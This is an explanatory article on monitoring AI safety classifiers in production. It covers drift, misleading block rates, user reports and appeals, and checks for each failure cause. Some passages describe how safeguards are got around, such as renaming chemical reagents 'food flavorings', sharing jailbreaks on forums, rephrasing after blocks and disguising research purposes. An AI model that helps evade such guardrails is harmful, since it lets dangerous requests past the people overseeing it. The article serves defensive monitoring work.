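# Monitoring AI safety classifiers in production: detecting degradation and repeated failures without waiting for user reports

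## Safety classifiers in live use and why their errors go unseen

A guardrail is a classifier that labels a prompt, a reply, or both together as safe or unsafe, so that an application built on a language model can pass or block them. Companies run guardrails because a model's own safety training does not stop every harmful request. The guardrail is often a language model too, prompted or fine-tuned for this job, and it checks every message. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several guardrails running at once over live conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, each looking for one type of harm. When one flags a conversation, Anthropic can steer Claude's reply with added instructions, stop the reply, or take action against the account. Guardrails make mistakes, and the operator of the application usually cannot see them directly.

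### From message to verdict

Guardrails differ in how much of the conversation they receive. Some products check the prompt and the reply separately. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) studies a guardrail that receives each prompt together with the model's reply and returns one verdict for the pair. Anthropic switched to this design after attackers got around separate checks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that attackers got the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which looks innocent to a classifier that receives only the reply.

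A classifier's verdict normally comes from a score, which people usually read as the probability that the item is unsafe. OpenAI's free moderation service, described in the guide *Moderation*, takes text or images and returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of thirteen categories of harm. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores about 0.86 for violence and about 0.38 for graphic violence, and the service flags only violence. Guardrails that are language models produce words, so their score has to come from the step before, when the model assigns probabilities to possible words. Llama Guard, an open guardrail from Meta, begins its answer with "safe" or "unsafe", and *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails for local varieties of language, derives the score from the probability the model gives to that first word.

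The threshold is the score above which the application blocks or flags an item. If the threshold for graphic violence is 0.3, the war film exceeds it in that category too. A lower threshold catches more harmful material but also blocks more harmless material, and this tradeoff is unavoidable as long as the scores of harmful and harmless items overlap. A score of 0.2 means a 20 percent chance of harm only if the scores are calibrated, so that about 20 percent of the items scored 0.2 are harmful. OpenAI warns customers who build rules on its scores that they may need to recalibrate those rules, because it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model. After an upgrade, a threshold of 0.5 can therefore block or flag different items even if the operator has changed nothing.

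### Misses and false blocks

A miss is a harmful item that the guardrail passes (a false negative), and a false block is a harmless item that it blocks (a false positive). Sandoval and Topcu point out that every wrong "safe" verdict is a miss and every wrong "unsafe" verdict is a false block. So anyone looking for misses has to search the traffic that the guardrail passed, which is nearly all traffic.

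Recall is the share of harmful items that the guardrail catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the probability that a malicious query passes and the probability that a benign query passes, which equal one minus recall and one minus the false-positive rate. Precision is the share of blocked items that were harmful. Because it is calculated over harmful and harmless items together, it depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all traffic that is harmful. The operator does not control prevalence and cannot observe it directly.

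All of this assumes that someone decides what counts as harmful. Sandoval and Topcu note that there is no agreed formal definition of safety for language models. They count a verdict as wrong when it conflicts with the deployer's written policy, as applied by human reviewers or by a judge model (a language model that labels items under that policy). Accuracy is therefore always measured against a particular deployer's policy, and degradation is a fall in that accuracy.

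A hypothetical chatbot service handles 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 2,000 (0.2 percent) are harmful. Its guardrail has a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent, so it catches 1,800 harmful messages, misses 200, and blocks 4,990 of the 998,000 harmless ones. Because harmful messages are so rare, only about 27 percent of the 6,790 blocks are correct (the guardrail's precision). Nearly three in four blocked messages are harmless, even though the guardrail blocks only one harmless message in 200. The low prevalence also makes accuracy close to useless as a measure, since this guardrail is right 99.5 percent of the time and one that blocked nothing would be right 99.8 percent of the time.

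Real false-positive rates can be much lower. Over one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.05 percent on harmless queries, compared with the 0.38 percent that its earlier system had added. At 0.05 percent, the invented service would have 499 false blocks a day and a precision of 78 percent. But Anthropic built those classifiers mainly to block requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A guardrail that also covers harassment, fraud and self-harm may much more often encounter harmless queries that resemble harmful ones.

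In the service's logs, the 200 misses can't be told apart from the 993,010 harmless messages that the guardrail rightly passed, because each is a line with the verdict "safe". *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) notes that ordinary software can trigger a warning when a function receives input of the wrong type, whereas machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently". *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) notes that a guardrail classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95 to 80 percent produces no error signal until someone supplies true labels, which seldom arrive in real time in production. A periodic offline test may find the problem only after days or weeks.

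### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the traffic or in the guardrail's scores. The vocabulary for it is inconsistent. According to the survey *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), Moreno-Torres and colleagues made a first attempt to standardise it in 2012, but new terms have kept appearing since. For guardrails, it is enough to divide drift into the three types used in *DC-Check* (2022), a checklist for developers of machine-learning systems.

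The inputs can change while the rules stay the same, which is called covariate shift. Suppose the hypothetical service opens in Singapore and its new customers write in Singlish. A request for a phishing email is as harmful as before, but a guardrail trained on standard English may score it differently.

Under label shift, the share of harmful traffic changes. For example, after news of a profitable scam, twice as many people might ask for phishing emails, in the usual words. If this doubles the service's harmful messages to 4,000, the guardrail catches 3,600 and misses 400. Its recall is still 90 percent, but it lets through twice as many harmful messages as before, which matters to the operator.

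The policy can also change what counts as harmful, so that the same message gets a different correct label. This is called concept drift, and Anthropic's rules on politics are an example. The company used to prohibit all lobbying and campaign content. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed the ban to uses that are deceptive or disruptive, or that target voters, so a request for help with an honest campaign speech stopped being a violation on 15 September 2025. The rules have since changed again. Most of the changes in Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), in force since 12 November, clarify existing rules, but Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that the outright ban on personalised vote targeting by campaigns is gone. A guardrail built on the older wording would keep giving the same verdicts, and some of them would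 now be false blocks.

Operators can also add rules to a policy. Sandoval and Topcu tested a policy with an added clause under which a reply breaks the rules if it agrees to help with something harmful, even if it contains no harmful material. Two of their three guardrails had never been trained to enforce such a rule, and on one public dataset those two had recall about twelve points lower on it than on the rules their training covered. Adding that clause would make an operator's guardrail less accurate immediately, even if users' messages and the scores those messages receive stayed the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of methods for estimating how common a class is, ranks this kind of shift as the hardest for any learned model, because nothing in the model's training data reflects the change.

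In practice, these changes occur together. A jailbreak (a prompt written to get round safety measures) that spreads on a forum changes the wording of the traffic and raises the share of it that is harmful in the same week.

### Drift and degradation come apart

Inputs can drift without making a classifier less accurate, and this is probably more common than degradation without visible drift. In tax season, for example, a general chatbot gets many more tax questions, but a guardrail that handles tax questions well remains as accurate as before. Rabanser and colleagues observe that distributions shift constantly in practice and that the changes are often benign. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) build on this point in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, arguing that a warning system should ignore shifts that leave performance roughly unchanged, since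 nobody needs to step in or retrain.

A drift detector's benchmark results may not show whether it can detect lost accuracy. Leong ran a statistical test on the scores of four guardrails across 800 simulated runs, in which the traffic changed from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. The test detected the change in scores in about 87 percent of runs. But a guardrail that correctly gave every harmful prompt a high score would also have set off the alarm. Leong acknowledges that the benchmark measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not of lost accuracy.

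### What a steady block rate can hide

The number that every operator already has is the block rate, the share of traffic that the guardrail blocks. It is tempting to watch it and relax while it stays flat. It is the sum of two parts:

block rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

That is one observed number and three unknown ones, so very different situations can produce the same value. Here are four possible days at the invented service:

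| Day | Harmful messages | Recall | Caught | Missed | False blocks | All blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2,000 | 90% | 1,800 | 200 | 4,990 | 6,790 |
| Recall falls, harmful traffic rises | 2,571 | 70% | 1,800 | 771 | 4,987 | 6,787 |
| Recall falls alone | 2,000 | 70% | 1,400 | 600 | 4,990 | 6,390 |
| Harmful traffic doubles | 4,000 | 90% | 3,600 | 400 | 4,980 | 8,580 |

When recall falls to 70 percent and harmful traffic rises to about 2,571 messages, the guardrail still catches about 1,800 of them. Total blocks differ from the normal day by only three, even though misses have almost quadrupled. These numbers were chosen to make the totals nearly match, but the fall in recall and the rise in harmful traffic can easily have the same cause, because people who find a prompt that gets past the guardrail tend to reuse it and share it. Sandoval and Topcu explain that harmful traffic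 the guardrail misses is counted as passed traffic and leaves the block count unchanged.

The other rows are hardly more helpful to someone who sees only the last column. When only recall falls, blocks drop by 6 percent, but they would drop by the same amount if the false-positive rate improved from 0.5 to 0.46 percent, so an operator might mistake the failure for an improvement. Blocks rise most on the day harmful traffic doubles, although the guardrail's accuracy hasn't changed. Meta's *Content actioned*, which explains the company's count of posts removed or otherwise acted on, describes a similar problem using a spam attack. If spammers share 10 million posts with the same malicious link and Meta removes them all, the count rises sharply, mostly because the spam was easy to detect. Afterwards, the count may fall steeply even while detection improves.

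*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained a toxicity classifier for comment moderation on earlier comments from a public collection and ran it on comments from 2017. The share of comments flagged as toxic fell by only about 0.1 percentage points, while missed toxic comments rose by 1.2 points as a share of all comments. The paper's measure of overall change in wording was 0.08, far below its alarm level of 0.30, even though the share of comments attacking people's identity had risen by more than three points. Misses as a share of all comments will rise if toxic comments become more common, even if recall stays constant, and recall on the 2017 comments was 84.5 percent, close to the 85 percent target used to set the threshold. The experiment is therefore good evidence that misses can grow while the flag rate stays steady, but weaker evidence that recall fell much.

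An operator at the invented service therefore needs to find out whether recall or the false-positive rate has changed under the current policy. This requires some labelled traffic, because the block rate cannot show it. The operator also needs to know where the change occurred, because a loss confined to Singlish or to one type of abuse can be hidden in a daily average over a million messages. Retraining is expensive, so the operator also needs to know whether it would help. It probably would not do much on the day when harmful traffic doubles, since the guardrail itself has not got worse. If the supplier's upgrade has moved the scores, a new threshold may be enough. If people have found wording that the guardrail does not recognise, or the policy has a clause that its training never covered, the guardrail needs to be retrained on new examples.

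## What user reports reveal and what they miss

Users label some of this traffic for free. When the guardrail blocks a harmless question, the user may complain, and a reviewer can then decide whether the verdict was wrong. Operators already rely on user reports to some extent. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a two-pillar framework in which classifiers look for violations and users report the problems they come across. The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU law that lets users challenge a platform's decisions about their content and accounts, and the figures platforms publish under it are evidence of how such challenges turn out.

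### From errors to reports

An error becomes a report only if someone notices it and then takes the trouble to tell the operator:

expected reports = errors × chance that someone notices × chance that this person reports it

The hypothetical service from before has 4,990 false blocks a day. Suppose that 90 percent of the people affected notice, and that 1 percent of those report it. The operator then gets about 45 reports a day. Here is what happens when one or two of the factors change:

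| Situation | False blocks | Noticed | Reported once noticed | Expected reports a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 4,990 | 90% | 1% | 45 |
| False-positive rate doubles | 9,980 | 90% | 1% | 90 |
| A report button appears beside each block | 4,990 | 90% | 2% | 90 |
| Blocks become silent | 4,990 | 20% | 1% | 10 |
| Rate doubles and blocks become silent | 9,980 | 20% | 1% | 20 |

Users file 90 reports both when the guardrail becomes twice as bad and when there is a new button. In the last row, false blocks double while reports fall by more than half.

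Misses are much harder to detect from user reports. Someone who asks for a phishing email and gets one has no reason to report it. Reports have to come from people who got output they did not want, or from someone else who saw it. Suppose that someone recognises half of the service's 200 daily misses as mistakes, and that one in 500 of those people reports it. The service would then receive 0.2 reports of misses a day, or 1.4 a week. It has 25 times as many false blocks as misses, but it gets about 225 times as many reports of false blocks.

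If recall then falls from 90 to 70 percent, misses triple to 600 a day and the operator should expect 4.2 reports a week. That increase is hard to distinguish from chance. Assuming that reports arrive independently, four or more would come in during about 5 percent of normal weeks and only about 60 percent of weeks at the lower recall. An operator who treated four or more reports in a week as an alarm would get a false alarm about every four months and would still miss the drop in recall in two weeks out of five. A news story about chatbot safety could also triple the reports with no change in the guardrail.

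All of these chances are invented, and real ones are difficult to measure.

### Complaints about blocks

Users who are wrongly blocked have a reason to complain because they wanted the answer, and their reports can arrive within minutes if the application has a feedback command. But users can only report a block they can see, and some guardrails send suspicious requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that do this for security work in Codex, the company's coding agent, rerouting suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI asks users to report wrong reroutes through the feedback command, but at the time only the newest test version of the command-line tool told users when a reroute happened.

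In *Ask HN* (2026), a February 2026 post on the forum Hacker News, a paying user describes discovering a switch to the older model without being notified. Codex had become much slower during the afternoon and felt different, so the user turned on detailed logs and found the older model's name in them. It is unclear whether the classifier was wrong in this case. Few people would check the logs, and the rest would probably assume that the service was just slow that afternoon.

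### Appeals

An appeal asks the operator to reverse a decision, usually a ban or a removal. Someone who has lost an account notices and has a strong reason to appeal, but appealing takes time and effort. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* tells users to log in with the banned account and fill out a form, and says only that the company will reply as soon as it can.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). In the same period, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, so about 11 percent of appeals succeeded. A ban is a decision about an account, often after repeated violations, so these figures don't count false blocks by a guardrail, but both kinds of data are hard to interpret for the same reason. If the accounts whose owners did not appeal had been wrongly banned at the same rate,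 about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. That estimate is surely too high, since someone who runs a batch of fake accounts has little reason to appeal when they are banned. But the true number could be well above 42,000, and it can't be estimated more closely from appeals alone.

Trends are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals for the second half of 2024. For the next six months, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 bans, a drop of more than a third, but almost as many appeals (35,000). About 4 percent of appeals succeeded in late 2024, and that share had more than doubled by 2026. This could mean that bans became less accurate, that reviewers became more generous, or that different kinds of people were appealing.

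Social networks and online shops receive far more appeals. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own procedures. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculates from the largest platforms' reports that they wholly or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1 percent of 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025. YouTube reversed 9.6 percent, TikTok 46.2 percent and the shopping site SHEIN 93.5 percent.

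Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the law provides to a self-graded error rate. It covers only decisions that someone contested, and people contest the decisions they think they can win. A seller who loses a product listing also has different reasons to complain from a teenager who loses a video. Platforms can discourage complaints as well. By Maynard's count, YouTube issued about 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints in those six months. So SHEIN's figure does not mean that its moderation is ten times worse than YouTube's. Within one service, however, each reversed decision is a confirmed error with the original text attached, so a team can see what the classifier got wrong.

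Report statistics also depend on whether the operator counts duplicates. *Report Appeals*, a page from Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, covers roughly 7,700 user appeals, of which 19 percent were duplicates. Excluding them raises the approval rate from 43 percent to about 52 percent. A daily total would not distinguish fifty reports about one popular jailbreak from fifty reports about fifty different failures.

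### Ratings

Clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button takes less effort than filing an appeal, and each click reaches the operator's logs at once, but hardly anyone clicks. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google, covering 372 developers and about 36,000 turns of conversation. The developers rated about 200 turns, or 0.6 percent, in 2 percent of their conversations. Nam and colleagues attribute this to people not wanting to interrupt their work.

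The researchers then had a language model judge the mood of each follow-up prompt, on the theory that people's phrasing shows whether the last reply satisfied or annoyed them. The model detected a reaction in about 8 percent of turns, and most of these reactions were negative. Users had also rated only 32 of those turns, roughly 1 percent. This is one rough estimate of the last factor in the formula, the chance that someone with an opinion about a reply formally registers it. It comes from professionals using their employer's own tool, and the public may behave differently.

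An operator could use mood to find many more complaints about false blocks, although the model's label agreed with human reviewers only 75 percent of the time. Nam and colleagues also warn that mood reflects the user's perception. A developer can be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a subtly wrong one.

Sparse user reports make estimates of a classifier's misses biased as well as imprecise, because satisfied users mostly just leave. In the chat logs behind *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), positive feedback makes up only 1.25 percent of user messages, because people often end the conversation once they have what they want. Someone who has obtained working instructions for fraud presumably does the same. When users do rate a harmful reply, they may rate it highly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Claude that could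 leave people with distorted beliefs, or with moral judgments and actions that were not really their own. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for this got a thumbs-up through Claude's feedback buttons at a higher rate than the baseline.

Many of those conversations would not break a typical guardrail's policy, and the study filtered out users with malicious intent. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat a good rating as a sign that a reply was safe. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had apparently acted on a false belief Claude had confirmed went on believing it. They add that people who later regret following Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to say so. An operator who retrained a guardrail to improve user ratings could end up with one that passes more of this material.

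### Reports of harmful content from other people

On a social network, strangers see harmful posts and some report them. TikTok received 56,549 user reports of illegal hate speech in the second half of 2025, covering 30,128 separate items, and the median time to action was 3.05 hours, according to Social Media Today. Of the content it removed for breaking its rules, TikTok said it took down 96.3 percent before any user reported it. That percentage leaves out posts that neither TikTok's systems nor its users caught, so it does not measure recall.

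Outside review can find both kinds of moderation error. Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that hears disputes under the EU's Digital Services Act, received more than 24,000 complaints in the year to March 2026. Courthouse News reports that the centre found platforms leaving up hateful posts and deleting legitimate ones.

A chatbot conversation usually has one human reader, and if that reader wanted the harmful reply, nobody else is there to report it. Outsiders learn about a miss when the reply causes real-world harm, when it appears on a forum, or when they go looking for misses themselves. Researchers, journalists and campaigners have a reason to look, and they are probably the most dependable source of reports about misses.

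In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested how OpenAI responds to user reports about ChatGPT (*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*). Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders, sometimes saying the material was for a presentation. ChatGPT produced fictional suicide notes and plans for very low-calorie diets. The next day, the researchers reported the 20 replies they considered most harmful, one at a time, through OpenAI's form for EU users. After two weeks they had received one answer, which took seven days and did not identify the report it was about. OpenAI may have acted on some of the other reports without replying, and the researchers' definition of harm may not match the company's policy, but users who hear nothing back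 have less reason to report again.

Reports also need checking before they can serve as labels. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* mentions cases where reviewers found a different kind of violation from the one the reporter had selected, and cases where they found none. A chart of raw reports by category would therefore partly reflect how users interpret the options in the reporting menu.

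### Four weeks of complaints about Claude

The most detailed public account of how user complaints lead to the discovery of a fault is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025. It concerns the quality of Claude's answers, not a guardrail. On 5 August, a bug began sending about 0.8 percent of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. Some users complained within days, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the normal variation in feedback. It introduced two more bugs on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August, a routine change to how it spread traffic between servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, reaching 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

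By late August, complaints had become frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to open an investigation. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the team did not immediately connect the increase to a change made that day. Anthropic deployed the routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the bug began. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message routed to the wrong kind of server.

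The complaints were hard to use partly because they contradicted each other. Once the system had sent a user's message to a wrong server, it tended to send follow-ups there too, so some users were badly affected while others saw nothing unusual. One of the later bugs was much easier to spot because it could put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic rolled it back after eight days. The obvious symptoms may have helped, although the investigation was already starting by then.

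These were close to ideal conditions for user reports, because many of the people affected were programmers who wanted good answers and had good reason to complain about bad ones. Reports still took a month to reveal the problem. They could easily take longer to reveal that a guardrail has started missing more harmful requests.

Long delays before discovery seem to be common across AI failures. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classifies 53 percent of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning that people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks to months later. The incidents come from sources such as court documents and company postmortems, so the sample excludes failures that nobody discovered.

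### Failures that no monitor was built to see

Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation that its users noticed, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company concluded that it needs a continuous signal from users in addition to better tests. OpenAI had a similar experience a few weeks later. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) explains that public complaints led the Codex team to investigate, although neither its own use of the product nor its main metrics showed a problem. The team improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a report to the exact hardware that produced the reply, and was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day.

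It found several small faults but no single large one. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. Users also complained that tasks were taking too long, although the team's measurements showed that response times had improved. In some of the reported sessions, the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits. A response-time monitor would not have caught this, because each response could be fast while the whole task was slow.

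Users can notice failures that an operator's monitoring misses because no one thought to measure them. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) reports that people reading the output from a user's perspective found roughly 70 percent of the silent failures in one agent system. A guardrail's users might likewise notice that it blocks every message containing a certain surname, which no one would put on a dashboard in advance.

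Reports can also give the team access to evidence. Anthropic's privacy controls restrict when engineers may read conversations, particularly those users have not submitted as feedback, and this slowed the September investigation. A useful report about a guardrail would include the conversation and the classifier's score, threshold and version, so that someone can reproduce the verdict. With even a few such reports, the team knows where to search, no matter how poorly the number of reports reflects the error rate.

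Finally, complaints can show that the written policy is wrong. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that silently passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. Users learned about it from a 319-page safety document, and researchers objected online. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the day after the release the company said it would tell users every time a request fell back to the weaker model, and that a spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff".

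This did not require anyone to find an incorrect verdict. The safeguard could have been classifying every request as intended, in which case a reviewer or judge model applying the written policy would have marked every verdict correct. The complaints also did not settle what the policy should be. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that everyone except the leading lab should be free to use the top model for frontier AI work, but Anthropic kept the restriction. Now that the fallback is visible, Anthropic should expect more complaints about wrongly flagged requests, even if the classifier makes no more mistakes than before.

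## How guardrails fail after deployment, and the direct checks for each cause

A user who complains about a wrong verdict can rarely tell the operator what caused it. The same false block might come from an unfamiliar dialect, a supplier's upgrade, an outdated rule or a bug in the code that reads the score, and these need different repairs. Some causes are also much easier to check for than others. An operator needs labelled Singlish messages to test whether a guardrail works on Singlish, but only has to compare two counts to check whether the guardrail is running at all.

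### New kinds of traffic

Developers train guardrails on text collected and labelled in advance, and live traffic can look quite different. *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) describes this problem in self-harm detectors, which are often trained on human writing from sources like social media. These detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks from the same narrow domain, but in a real application they also have to judge text written by a language model, on any subject. Zhang and Ren found that performance then dropped drastically, with so many false refusals that the guardrails became almost unusable. They suspected two causes, the move from a narrow domain to an open one and the difference between human and machine writing, and ran five experiments on possible remedies.

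A chatbot's reply to a worried parent, for instance, may list the warning signs of self-harm and give a crisis line number. That reply uses many of the same words as a post by someone in danger, so a detector that relies heavily on vocabulary may block it.

This kind of detector is unsuited to the job from the first day, but the benchmark doesn't show it. An operator can cause the same mismatch later by replacing the chatbot's model. The new model will phrase its replies differently, so a guardrail that checks replies will receive unfamiliar text even if the users haven't changed. The self-harm detector made the kind of error that users notice. But if a new model phrased harmful replies more politely and the guardrail began to pass them, hardly anyone would complain.

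The most direct check is to run the guardrail on a labelled sample of the application's own prompts and replies, formatted exactly as the guardrail will receive them. The operator should do this before launch and whenever the chatbot's model changes. But the sample only represents traffic from the day it was collected. Leong lists several ways traffic can move away from it, including gradual changes in language, messages that mix several languages, and attacks that build a harmful request out of harmless parts, and nobody can write test items for all of these in advance.

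The operator can count messages by language, country, length and app version. When a group that barely existed last month reaches a few percent of traffic, the operator can send some of that group's messages for labelling. The counts show where the guardrail lacks testing, but not whether it is failing there, and a new way of phrasing a harmful request in ordinary English won't change them.

### Users who adapt to enforcement

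A determined user learns from each block and can rephrase the request. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, describes five cases in which users got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research to evade its safeguards. In 30 days of activity, Anthropic found about 35 separate, potentially concerning research efforts. The people in the five cases were working scientists, and the company could not be sure whether they meant harm. Reviewers who label such requests may be just as uncertain, so even a carefully labelled sample might not show how many of them a guardrail got wrong.

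When Leong tried template jailbreaks on fine-tuned safety classifiers, only 1 percent succeeded. A method that repeatedly rewords a request succeeded 3.3 percent of the time, although Leong gave it a reduced budget. Users of a live service can make far more attempts and share what works. A jailbreak detector also loses recall as new jailbreaks appear if nobody retrains it.

Anthropic has found some of this misuse by adding a second detector that works differently. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives Claude a short instruction after each reply to assess the safety of the conversation. The assessment covers whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the type of harm, the priority for human review, and whether Claude refused. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed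 the conversation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has used self-assessment to find large-scale misuse that its other methods had not identified.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. These percentages measure agreement with another model, so misuse that both miss does not lower them. At the hypothetical service with a million messages a day, a 1 percent false-positive rate would mean almost 10,000 false flags daily. That is far too many for automatic blocking but may be acceptable for a queue that people review in order of priority.

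A fixed test set is of little use against a trick that nobody at the company knows about. Once someone finds the trick, the operator can add examples of it to the set and check that the next version of the guardrail catches them.

### Updates to the model underneath

Many guardrails depend on a model that can change while the guardrail stays the same. Some are small classifiers that take as input a larger model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent text. When the larger model changes, the same text gets different numbers, but the small classifier still applies the weights it learned for the old ones.

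Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They took 10,000 public comments from news sites, half of them toxic, and computed embeddings with two small open models from the Qwen family. They then trained a logistic regression on the embeddings. This simple classifier converts a weighted sum of each embedding's numbers into a probability. Finally, they artificially perturbed the embeddings of the test comments and ran the classifier on them without retraining it. They did not compare two real versions of a model.

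Their main measure was ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two harmful messages score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful message scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless message, so ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 83 percent. A perfect classifier gets 100 percent, and random scores get about 50 percent.

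A perturbation that the paper describes as a turn of about one degree cut the classifier's ROC-AUC from 85 to 50 percent, which is no better than chance. Its mean confidence (the average probability it gave to its chosen label) fell by only 14 percent, from 0.85 to 0.73. Confidence was above 0.8 for 72 percent of its wrong verdicts. When it reported 90 percent confidence, it was right 56 percent of the time.

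Sahoo and colleagues attribute this to how logistic regression works. Small random changes to hundreds of numbers can add up to a large random change in the total, often enough to turn a positive total negative and reverse the verdict. But the changes don't systematically move the total closer to zero, and the classifier reports near certainty for any total far from zero.

The figure of one degree is doubtful. The paper's formula for random noise changes each of the 896 numbers in an embedding of length 1 by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 0.02. Together, these changes have a length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, which turns the embedding by roughly 31 degrees. The paper also tested a perturbation that pushes every embedding in the same direction, for which a setting of 0.02 does give about one degree. But that push adds nearly the same amount to every item's total, so it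 should leave the ranking, and therefore ROC-AUC, almost unchanged. This makes the collapse that the paper reports in that case hard to explain. The experiment is better evidence that a frozen classifier can stay confident after becoming useless than that a tiny change can ruin it.

Sahoo and colleagues caution that real updates may behave differently, and they say the size of the changes in production is unknown. Light fine-tuning might barely change the embeddings, while a completely new model might produce embeddings unrelated to the old ones. They also report that harmful and harmless comments were harder to separate in the embeddings of an instruction-tuned model than in those of a base model. But the tuned model was also larger, with about 4 billion parameters compared with 0.6 billion, so tuning may not be the reason.

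Ordinary monitoring seems more likely to detect such a failure than the paper suggests. The paper argues that detection would be unreliable because confidence stays fairly high, but a fall in average confidence from 0.85 to 0.73 is easy to see over thousands of messages, and a test that compares current scores with a reference sample might well raise an alarm. The alarm would not show that the guardrail was doing no better than chance. The operator needs labelled data to find that out, and Sahoo and colleagues recommend testing on it at every model update.

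The simplest way to do this is to keep a fixed, labelled test set and rerun it after each update. Reusing the same items gives much clearer evidence of a small loss than drawing new ones each time. Suppose the set contains 1,000 harmful items, and the guardrail catches 900 of them before an upgrade and 870 after it. If these results came from two separate random samples, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4 percent of the time. But because both versions classified the same items, the operator can count the verdicts that changed. Suppose 40 items went from caught to missed and 10 went from missed to caught. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in 40,000 upgrades.

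The harmless part of the set has to be larger. At a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent, 1,000 harmless items produce about five false blocks, and doubling the rate would add only five more. With 20,000 items, the same change would raise the count from about 100 to 200.

ROC-AUC alone is not enough for this comparison, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an upgrade halved every score, ROC-AUC would stay the same, but a guardrail that blocks everything above 0.5 would stop blocking anything. The operator should also measure recall and the false-positive rate at the live threshold. If those have changed and ROC-AUC has not, a new threshold may be enough. Retraining after every model update, as Sahoo and colleagues recommend, seems unnecessary when the test set shows no loss.

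Some of the updates that call for a rerun are easy to forget. With self-assessment, the model that holds the conversation also judges it, so every new Claude model is a new guardrail. Zhang and colleagues count this as an advantage because the assessments improve as the models do. Even if they improve on average, detection of a particular type of harm could get worse from one version to the next. Suppliers may also change a model without announcing it, so it makes sense to rerun at least part of the test set every day. A good result shows that the guardrail still handles the items in the set, but as those items age, it can do equally well on them while missing more and more of the harm in current traffic.

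### A changed policy

When the rules change, the operator may have to change the guardrail too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes such a change to a classifier that had been blocking too many harmless questions about biology. Anthropic rewrote the document that defines prohibited and allowed content, adding detailed exemptions for benign uses, and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then produced new training data from the revised document, retrained the classifier, and verified that it still generally triggered for harmful and dual-use research content. The new version triggers for many fewer benign requests than the one Anthropic launched with Fable 5.

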